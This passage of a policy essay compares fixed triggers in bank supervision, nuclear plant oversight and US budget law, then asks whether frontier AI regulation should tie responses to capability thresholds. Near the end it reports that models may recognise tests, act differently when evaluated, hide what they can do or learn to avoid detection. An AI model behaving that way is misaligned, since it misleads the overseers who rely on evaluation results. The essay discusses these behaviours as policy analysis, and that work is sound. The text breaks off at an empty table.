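Much of this is because capital lags behind other signs of trouble. In early 2008, bad loans and foreclosed property made up about 4.5% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at healthy ones. Regulators had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed on a watch list, a median of 631 days before they failed. Yet nearly half of the failing banks spent no more than two quarters in the undercapitalized categories. In 108 of the 270 failures, the bank was already significantly or critically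 undercapitalized when prompt corrective action (PCA) first applied, so the milder steps had no time to work.

Bank regulators could act before the compulsory steps of prompt corrective action (PCA) began, but they often didn't. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% received their first enforcement action outside PCA in the last 90 days before failure. Congress had fixed the response only for the late stage, and most of the delay occurred in the early stage, when regulators had discretion.

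Prompt corrective action probably had benefits that don't show up in a comparison of failed banks. FDIC officials said banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and that capital may have kept some of them from failing. Regulators also said the closure rule helped state officials resist pressure to keep a failing bank open. The 90-day notice gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank, and FDIC officials said this raised their bids.

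### What later research adds

Reported capital also depends on whether a bank admits its losses. If the bank with $5 million in capital has $3 million in worthless loans, its true leverage ratio is about 2%. Until it writes the loans off, it reports 5% and meets the standard for a well-capitalized bank.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations to study how such losses are revealed. Banks often corrected their accounts just after an examination, and those corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capitalization over its last five years. The trigger therefore depends on examiners who can inspect the loans and make the bank correct its accounts.

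The same study found that only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had been subject to PCA. This is not directly comparable with the 270 out of 295 in the crisis figures, which includes every bank whose capital fell into one of the three lowest categories. Correia and colleagues counted published enforcement actions. A bank can enter a category and come under its restrictions without receiving a formal PCA order.

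Earlier action seems to save money. Federal and state examiners took turns examining some banks, and the federal examiners were stricter, so chance partly determined which banks had a stricter examiner when the crisis began. Stricter supervision made a bank more likely to fail, but the banks that failed under it closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to their assets. Stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis. This is evidence for strictness, which here came from examiners' judgement as well as from rules.

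Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated that closing 433 banks too late between 2007 and 2014 could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's total closure costs. Florida Atlantic University reports that, on Cole and White's alternative capital ratios, the banks had crossed the 2% threshold 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them. The estimate covers only banks that failed. An earlier trigger might also have closed some banks that would have recovered, and the losses from those closures would reduce the saving.

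In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, costing the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO noted that both had strong capital measures in 2022. Its *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified problems at the banks as early as 2018 but hadn't escalated their response in time. GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as concentrated assets or poor management, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. GAO also reported that regulators had considered such triggers after 2011 but did not adopt them. Capital is still the only measure that triggers the compulsory steps, more than three decades after the first warning that it was a late signal.

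### Colours and columns at nuclear plants

The thresholds in the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, come from agency policy rather than from Congress. The process covers seven areas of safety, called cornerstones, including equipment that limits accidents, emergency planning and security. Plant owners report about 20 performance indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. Each result receives a colour, from green (best) through white and yellow to red (worst).

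One indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months. It turns white above three shutdowns, yellow above six and red above 25. For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red.

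The *Action Matrix* turns the colours into a response. As UCS (2011), the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it, the matrix is the link between a plant's assessment and the responses the NRC must make. In the version the agency used in 2023, it worked broadly as follows:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results are green | Routine inspections; the owner corrects problems |
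| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or three white results in one cornerstone | A broader inspection, including causes the problems may share |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, several yellow ones, or long-lasting problems | A large inspection of the whole plant and an improvement plan, often with a formal commitment or order |
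| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the plant is safe | The plant may not operate |

The first four columns mainly use rules, but the last one uses a standard, because officials have to judge whether they still have reasonable assurance. Officials also have some choice in how they respond. NRC policy describes a "range" of actions for each column, and the agency's most senior staff official has to approve any deviation from that range. In 2004, for example, the agency used a deviation to give the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey more oversight than their column called for. It was worried that workers there did not feel free to report safety problems, and no indicator measured whether they did.

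Publicity makes it harder for the NRC to ignore a bad result. NRC (2017) guidance provides for a published assessment letter and a public meeting for every plant each year. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists every reactor's column in the NRC's Action Matrix for each quarter from late 2000 to the end of 2023, so outsiders can check whether the agency followed its own rules.

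The indicators became less useful than the structure around them. In the early years, more than 99% of the reports from owners were green. The plants may have been performing well or the thresholds may have been too lenient, but either way the indicators did little to distinguish one plant from another. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining. The plant's indicators had all been green, but none of them measured corrosion there, and inspectors had missed it too.

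The NRC can also change its own thresholds. In the mid-2010s, it raised from two to three the number of white results in one cornerstone needed to put a plant in the third column. The change shows how easily an agency can loosen a trigger that no statute protects, although it applied to every plant and so didn't favour a particular owner. The agency issued another edition of its assessment manual in May 2026.

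### Congress and its own deadlines

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual limits on the federal deficit that were to fall to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit for the coming year was too far above the limit, automatic cuts across many programmes would remove the excess. Social Security and several programmes for the poor were exempt. In 1987, with the targets already out of reach, Congress replaced them with easier ones and postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993.

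| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986, and Congress voted to keep them after *Bowsher v. Synar* struck down the way officials had triggered them. In a budget deal at the end of 1987, Congress and President Reagan cancelled a later order for $23 billion in cuts. Cuts of about $16 billion began in October 1989, and Congress scaled them back within two months.

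The law tested a deficit forecast made around the start of the year and never checked the actual deficit. The forecast behind the 1989 order was about $116 billion, but the actual deficit was $221 billion. Because a wrong forecast led to no further cuts, the White House had a reason to make its forecasts optimistic. Congress could also make the deficit look smaller without saving anything, as it did when it moved a military payday from one fiscal year into another.

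By the summer of 1990, the law required cuts of roughly $85 billion, more than seven times the first round. Legislators judged that no one would accept them, and that autumn they replaced the fixed deficit targets with limits on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be paid for. The threat of the cuts still helped bring both parties to the negotiations that produced those rules.

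The automatic cuts in the Budget Control Act of 2011 were meant as a threat. The Act capped annual spending for ten years and gave a special committee of Congress until November 2011 to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. If the committee failed, cuts of about $109 billion a year would begin in January 2013. Half would fall on defence so that both parties had something to lose, but the committee still failed to find the savings.

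The cuts began on March 1, 2013, after Congress had postponed them by two months and reduced the first year's amount to about $85 billion. In April, the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave and flights ran late. Within about a week, Congress passed a law that let the agency move money to end the leave. Most other programmes got no such relief that spring. Congress then raised the caps for later years in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, by almost $300 billion over two years in the 2018 deal alone. It also labelled some ordinary defence spending as war costs, which the caps did not cover.

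One part of the 2011 law that has lasted is a 2% cut to most Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors. Congress suspended the cut during the pandemic but later restored it, and has extended it into the 2030s, partly because each extension counts as a saving that can offset new spending. The cut is small, and repealing it would leave a budget gap that legislators would have to fill.

### Why some triggers held

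The budget triggers failed to hold mainly because Congress was trying to bind itself, and a majority that could pass a budget could also change the target. A bank regulator can't amend the Prompt Corrective Action statute, so it has to follow it or use the override and explain why. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an intermediate amount of discretion over its Action Matrix, since it can rewrite the policy but has to defend the change to Congress and the public.

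The number of people hurt at once also mattered. When regulators close a small bank, its owners object, but depositors keep their insured money and another bank usually takes over the branches. A budget cut across most of the government creates opponents in every congressional district. PCA was also harder to apply to the largest banks. In the 2008 crisis, officials used emergency powers to support some of them because they feared that a collapse would spread. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time.

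Triggers were also easier to keep when the first response was modest. A white result at a nuclear plant brings an inspection, which the NRC can carry out without interrupting the power supply. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, each year of missed targets made the next cuts larger, so the law became harder to apply as the deficit worsened. PCA also has steps of increasing severity, but many banks deteriorated past the early ones before regulators used them.

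A trigger can do little good even when officials follow it. Regulators generally followed the capital rules of prompt corrective action (PCA), yet the insurance fund lost money on every bank that failed after reaching the PCA thresholds. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant was in good standing under rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was applying correctly. Whether officials follow a trigger depends largely on who can change it and how painful the required response is. Its usefulness depends on whether the measure it tracks changes before the harm occurs.

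### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI companies are more like the largest banks than the thousands of small banks to which PCA has mostly applied. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and many businesses rely on each of them. Suspending a leading model for all its users would provoke opposition more like that caused by the 2013 flight delays than by the closure of a rural bank. Officials would also deal with the same few companies year after year. Such repeated dealings made bank supervisors reluctant to act forcefully even when they had thousands of banks to oversee.

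The small number of companies also makes it hard to choose a threshold. After 2008, researchers could compare 295 failed banks with healthy ones and estimate how strongly a rise in bad loans predicted failure. No similar set of AI disasters exists, so a legislature choosing between a 40% and a 60% score on a weapons test can't look up how many dangerous models each threshold would have caught, or how many harmless ones it would have stopped.

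*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts international bank rules to AI, points to two other limits of the comparison. An auditor can check that a bank's assets and debts balance, but a model's capability has no such accounting identity. Banking regulators also needed decades of reporting before they could measure how trouble at one large institution might spread to others.

Bank measures also stay useful for years. The PCA percentages did not change from 1992 until after the 2008 crisis, and a leverage ratio of 4% meant much the same thing throughout. AI tests can lose their value within months, as AISI's hardest simulated network did. PCA's deadlines may be too slow for AI. If its 90-day limit had started with OpenAI's first warning about Astra, it would have expired two months after the model's release.

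In one respect, AI may be easier than banking to regulate with a trigger. A bank's capital falls only after it has lost money, whereas a capability test can find a dangerous skill before anyone has misused it. This advantage shrinks if a company runs the test only after its staff have begun using the model, and disappears if the trigger is based on incident reports.

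## The case for fixing the response in advance

When a test reveals a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it, a government has some time to act. The case for a tied response is that the government will use that time better if it has already decided what to do. The argument has four premises:

1. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.
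2. A government that waits to decide until a model crosses the threshold will be slow, or will be tempted to put off acting.
3. Developers who know the response in advance can prepare for it.
4. The government will keep its commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Agreement without a shared forecast

People disagree sharply about whether major AI risks are imminent. Karnofsky argues that they can still adopt an if-then commitment, as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain protections.

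Suppose a law commits the government to restricting an AI model if it can help novices make biological weapons, and the restriction would cost the economy $10 billion. A legislator who sees a 60% chance of such a model within ten years expects the law to cost $6 billion on average, while one who sees a 5% chance expects it to cost $500 million. The second legislator can support the law as cheap insurance because they think it will probably never apply.

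This works only if both legislators trust the test. If the sceptic also thinks there is a 40% chance that a harmless model will trigger the restriction, the expected cost rises to $4.5 billion, nearly all of it from false alarms. The two then disagree again, this time about where to set the threshold.

A more serious objection is that a promise to act later can displace action now. A legislator who has voted to restrict some future model can tell voters the problem is being handled, even if no company has to change anything yet. Habryka made a similar complaint, arguing that advocates should have worked on measures that slow AI development directly. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the lost time could matter because nobody knows how many untracked AI chips would be too many to control, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments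 may discover such a threshold only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

Whether a conditional law takes the place of immediate action depends on what it requires before any model reaches the threshold. If the law relies on a test result, developers have to run the test and report the score, and someone has to fund a laboratory that can check it. A government that wanted to regulate immediately would need the same things. But the objection that a conditional law takes the place of immediate action is correct about a bill that spends nothing and requires nothing until a model crosses the threshold.

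The objection also assumes that stronger measures were politically possible. In February, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that policymakers cared enormously about which safety practices were feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He works for Anthropic and was defending its decision to loosen its commitments, but few people in Congress were then proposing anything stricter. By December, members had proposed a licensing bill and an outright ban. Advocates who settle for a conditional law now may be giving up more than they would have in February.

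### Why officials might wait

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that officials who always choose the best action at the time can leave everyone worse off than officials who follow a rule. Economists usually call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the plan that was best to announce beforehand is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose 100 families would each gain $50,000 from living by the river, or $5 million in total. If they build there, floods will do $40 million of damage unless the government spends $20 million on a levee. Once the houses exist, the levee is worth building. The families can foresee this, so they build, and the public spends $20 million to give them a $5 million benefit.

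If the families believed that the government would never build a levee, they would live elsewhere, because each would face $400,000 of damage for a gain of $50,000. But a government that merely announces this policy will want to abandon it once the houses are built. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that people may come to disregard such announcements.

Kydland and Prescott also state the point mathematically. Let *S* be how well things turn out for society, *x₁* and *x₂* what people do in the first and second periods, and *π₂* the government's policy in the second. An official who chooses the policy only in the second period takes *x₁* as given and looks for the point where

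∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

An official who commits beforehand has to add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term measures how the expected policy changes people's earlier behaviour, and how much that change matters. In the flood example, it includes the effect of houses that families build because they expect a levee. If the term is zero, committing in advance gains nothing.

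Fixing the response in advance is meant to influence a developer's earlier decisions about safeguards. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on safeguards during training or leave them until later. If it leaves them, an official will eventually have to decide whether to allow the release of a finished model with weak safeguards and thousands of waiting customers. Allowing the release in return for a promise of repairs may be sensible at that point. But if developers expect officials to always do this, they have less reason to spend the $50 million.

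The official in this story may be competent and honest. Kydland and Prescott write that the case for rules is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil". Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation among the areas the idea has notably influenced. The supervisors of the 1980s, who saw banks weakening and held back, fit the pattern fairly well.

The best evidence against this premise comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, although the government had not committed in advance to doing so. A government with a usable legal power can act fast, and it may be tempted to do too much as well as too little. But one fast order doesn't show that officials will act reliably. The order followed a tip from one of Anthropic's investors, and there is no public record of a similar one when OpenAI declared that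 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Developers could not have worked out from these two cases which safeguards would keep a model on the market, so the order did little to encourage them to invest in the right ones.

### How much time there is

A restriction on a company's model is most useful while nobody can get the same capability elsewhere. That period ends when someone releases an equally capable *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months on its index of overall capability. In October, it put the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

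Suppose a company releases a closed model with a dangerous capability on March 1, 2027, and notifies the government 15 days later. Officials then take 90 days to review the evidence and another 45 to decide and issue an order. These periods are assumptions chosen to show the effect of delay, and no law sets them for frontier models as a group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The closed model goes on sale |
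| March 16 | The government receives the report |
| June 2 | Open-weight models catch up, if the gap is 93 days |
| June 14 | Officials finish their review; a tied response begins |
| July 29 | Without a tied response, officials issue their order |
| September 1 to October 1 | Open-weight models catch up, if the gap is six to seven months |

With a 93-day gap, the discretionary order arrives 57 days after the capability has spread. A tied response that starts as soon as the review ends is still 12 days late. In hacking, where the gap is longer, both arrive in time, but the tied response leaves at least eleven weeks to spare, compared with about one month for the discretionary order.

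The gap also depends on how researchers measure it. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models were about four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. An official who relied on public scores could therefore think a capability had spread when it hadn't.

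The gap between a frontier model's release and the release of a comparable downloadable model can also be shorter. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it an overall score of 55, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra. On that measure, a model at least as capable as Astra was due to be downloadable within 62 days of Astra's release. The score doesn't show that Kimi could match Astra at hacking.

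Once a model's weights are public, a later government order can do little about them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Restricting a closed model doesn't stop Moonshot or anyone else from catching up, so a US order would mostly gain time. Its value depends on how people use that time, for example to repair software that the model can attack. A response fixed in advance should therefore include help for defenders as well as a restriction on the developer.

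The available time could shrink sharply if AI takes over AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's models did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. They estimate that after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months. At that speed, the 150 days in the example would cover roughly four years of progress at today's pace. The estimate depends on limited data and assumes that nothing, such as a shortage of computing power, slows research down.

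Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow. Their argument is close to the case for tying responses to thresholds. But most of the preparations they recommend, including emergency plans and tools to pause particular research, would still leave officials to decide when to use them.

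### Preparing for a known response

A developer that knows which protections the government will demand can start building them before its model needs them. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company thresholds as a roadmap for keeping safety and security in step with AI progress. Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 protections is the most detailed evidence that such a roadmap can change what a company does.

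Karnofsky believes that without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because the policy required strong protection. Other staff then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure outside companies selling the models also used the classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal made it easier to get their help.

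He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The policy also led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that this led the company to neglect more ordinary security work. A known response encourages developers to invest in the protections it names, so if a government names the wrong one, developers will invest too much in it.

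Uncertainty about the government's response can also discourage investment. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that companies were holding back from new sources of oil because they expected price controls later. Their patent example is closer to AI safeguards. Once a product has been invented, the public gains most if everyone can copy it freely, but if the government always allowed copying, people would invent less. Similarly, a government that promises to let a model go on sale once its safeguards pass a test may later prefer to keep the restriction to be safe. If developers expect that, they have less reason to pay for the safeguards. The government therefore has to commit in advance to lifting restrictions as well as imposing them.

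The main objection is that developers who know the consequences of crossing a threshold can also use that knowledge to avoid a finding that they have crossed it. Suppose a new model would bring in $300 million a month. A 30-day hold could cost its developer that much, while California's maximum fine for a misleading statement about risk is $1 million. Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he helped run the process, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

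Outside testing would remove some of this pressure, because the company would no longer be the only judge of its own model. An achievable response would also help. Karnofsky found that the ASL-3 goals for resisting jailbreaks motivated people because they were ambitious but possible. The next level appeared to require defences against state-backed hackers that Anthropic could not build in time without something close to a pause. Staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements, and hoped the requirement wouldn't apply soon. There is therefore good evidence for preparing early when developers can realistically build the protections, but poor evidence when the response amounts to an indefinite halt.

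### Whether the commitment would hold

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, imagines that people in 2020 had agreed to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, and proposes that companies act as if they had made the promise. They would pause until safety researchers agreed on the right protections and companies had put them in place. The Hugging Face hack went well beyond a toy example. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but the industry carried on.

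The 2020 promises are imaginary and were chosen with hindsight, so they don't show that anyone broke a commitment. People who would have found these behaviours alarming in 2020 may now live with them because they have become used to a growing danger, in which case a written commitment might have helped them resist this. Or they may have learned that some of the signs were less dangerous than they sounded. A rule that paused all AI development when a model showed "some degree of agentic capabilities" would have stopped many useful coding tools. The first explanation supports fixing responses in advance, while the second is a reason to be wary of fixing them too early. Each is probably true of some items on the list.

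Anthropic promised to pause, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. A law could bind their domestic competitors too, but the legislature that passed it could repeal it. Congress did much the same with its automatic budget cuts when they became painful.

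Kydland and Prescott anticipated this problem. They recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when officials departed from them, and procedures that would make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that new rules for taxes, spending and the money supply take effect only after a two-year delay.

Neither procedure suits AI well. A model crossing a dangerous threshold might count as an emergency, so an exception for emergencies could apply just when the commitment was supposed to hold. A rule that took effect today after a two-year delay would have been adopted in December 2024, five months before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. A legislature could still use the advice about simplicity. If a law bars any model from going on sale until the regulator has published a decision, anyone can see whether the government has kept to it.

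A commitment can be useful even if it can be broken. Repealing a law takes a public vote, and legislators have to explain why they want the model on sale before the review is over. A 30-day hold on one model gives them little reason to do that, especially if existing models stay available. A long halt across the whole industry would give them a strong reason, much as the flight delays of 2013 did. This premise is plausible for short, narrow restrictions and doubtful for the drastic ones that some advocates most want.

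### The response or the capacity to respond

Some of the benefits of fixing a response in advance might come from the preparation it requires. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate before deciding what the regulation will be. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. Building this capacity takes a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable may be too late.

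Winter and Bullock think that optimists and pessimists can agree to build the capacity even if they would later disagree about how to use it. That is easier to believe than the claim that they can agree on the response now. Building the capacity also doesn't require predicting which capability will turn out to be dangerous.

Barnett is more concerned with whether governments will still be physically able to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, including chip smuggling, the release of dangerous models, and training methods that need less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 after two years at the slowest rate, and about 3 × 10^22 at the fastest. Officials could not carry out a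 legal commitment to halt dangerous training if they didn't know where the chips were. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep a later halt possible, without imposing one now, by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and developing ways to monitor what the chips are doing.

If trained staff with a ready-made test could cut the review in the earlier example from 90 days to 30, that would save 60 days. Fixing the response in advance would also save the 45 days that officials spend deciding.

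| Preparation | Report | Review | Decision | Response begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 90 days | 45 days | Day 150 |
| Tied response only | 15 days | 90 days | None | Day 105 |
| Trained staff only | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | Day 90 |
| Both | 15 days | 30 days | None | Day 45 |

With a 93-day gap, trained staff alone would get the response in place three days before the capability spread. Both measures together would get it in place 48 days before. The time saved depends on the assumptions, and some reviews would take far longer. Anthropic's doubts about biological risk, for example, were still unresolved more than nine months after it activated ASL-3, according to Karnofsky. A larger staff might not have resolved them sooner. In such a case, the response would come in time only if the law applied while the doubt remained.

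Governments need capacity first, because a tied response cannot begin until someone has measured the value that triggers it. Capacity also helps against dangers that no legislator thought to list. But it doesn't remove the temptation to wait. Bank supervisors in the 1980s had examiners, legal powers and early warnings, and they still often delayed action. A tied response adds most where officials have a reliable test and the staff to run it but are reluctant to act on the result.

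## The case for discretion, and designs that answer it

Officials who hesitate to restrict a model after a worrying test result are sometimes right, because the test can be wrong. An official who looks at the whole situation may notice the mistake, but a fixed trigger applies anyway. A trigger can also reward evasion, go out of date, miss a danger, or force officials to do something harmful. Legislators can design against all of these problems, although some of the designs restore much of the officials' discretion.

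### When most flagged models are harmless

Suppose that 1 frontier model in 20 can help a novice make a biological weapon. A test catches 80% of the models that have this capability and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lacks the capability | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

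Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, have the capability. A regulator required to suspend every flagged model would suspend more than two harmless models for each dangerous one.

Even experts misjudge figures like these. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where mammograms catch 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer, because just 1% of those screened have it. Physicians often mistake the 80% for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, and a legislator could easily misread an AI test the same way.

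The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the capability is. If half of all models had it, 89% of flagged models would have it. Nobody knows what proportion of frontier models have it, so a legislature cannot work out beforehand what share of its alarms would be false.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the risk from a model depends not only on its capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. They would prefer to measure risk directly, but they think current estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict rule and should inform decisions instead.

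A staged response solves much of this problem. The first positive result triggers only limited steps, such as a second test and a short hold on release, and a confirmed result triggers a more severe restriction. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it will flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models again and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. About 77% of the models that both tests flag then have the capability. However, 18 of the 50 dangerous models now escape the restriction, up from 10 under a single test.

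But the errors of two similar tests are usually related. Suppose 50 of the 95 harmless models were flagged only because they recall biology well. Another set of biology questions would flag all 50 again, and the share of true alarms would rise only to about 37%. The second test therefore has to be a different kind of test. That is easier in hacking, where a second team can repeat an attack, than in biology, where the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results.

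A short hold is tolerable even with many false alarms, because there are few frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that developers would release about 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The test in the example would flag about two of these a year, and on average more than one would be harmless. A government could reasonably accept that many 30-day delays to guard against a biological weapon, but it could not reasonably ban the same models permanently on a single test result.

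### Keeping the reported value low

Developers can influence the number that triggers a response. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several disputes about what counts as training compute. Suppose a training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to repeat work after a crash and 1 × 10^25 to generate training text with another model. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over California's threshold, so the run crosses it only if the law counts all three.

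A careful definition can settle that question, but someone still has to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

A developer can also report its training compute honestly, stay below the threshold, and still build a highly capable model. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

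Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on capabilities would instead give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangerous properties of their own models. This would be especially harmful now, because much of what the public knows about the risks comes from those companies.

The model can also distort the result if it recognises a test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its system card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advised readers to consider the results together with its findings on the model's awareness of evaluations. METR (2026), writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, said it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that a traditional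 test before release could not settle the question, and that testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

The usual remedies are independent testing, several indicators instead of one, and a penalty for missing data. Mehta combines all three in a proposal for models that companies use internally. The proposal borrows the idea of a *buffer* from banking, where a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. An AI developer with a riskier model would owe more testing, stricter isolation of the model and slower deployment. Three measures determine how much:

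- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies the model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

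Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a compute-at-risk figure of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do, so the regulator uses the upper end of each estimate, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the figure to 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest tier.

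The company has also logged 1,680 hours of expert testing, but only 588 count towards the 1,000 it needs. Its own staff did 1,200 of the hours, and each of those counts as 0.3 of an hour. The model's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

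A rule like this penalizes missing data, but the penalty encourages disclosure only if disclosure can change the outcome. In the example, even if the company had disclosed everything about the tools and the autonomy factor had settled at 0.70, the upper estimate for reach would still have produced 5.25 × 10^25, and the company would have stayed in the strictest tier.

Using several indicators also has a drawback. Suppose the law restricts any model that tests positive on at least one of three unrelated tests, each as accurate as the one in the earlier example. It catches more than 99% of the dangerous models but also flags 27% of the harmless ones, and only about 16% of the flagged models have the capability. If all three tests must be positive, 96% of the flagged models have the capability, but the law misses nearly half the dangerous ones. A sensible compromise is to let any one indicator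 start a closer examination and to require agreement before imposing a burdensome restriction.

These remedies work best against developers who hide data or choose friendly testers. They work less well against a model that conceals what it can do, because the data is then wrong even if the developer reports all of it.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how fast a threshold can lose its meaning. The test, launched in March 2026, requires AI models to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. Ordinary people can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz from the spring, reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The later scores come from the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

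| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
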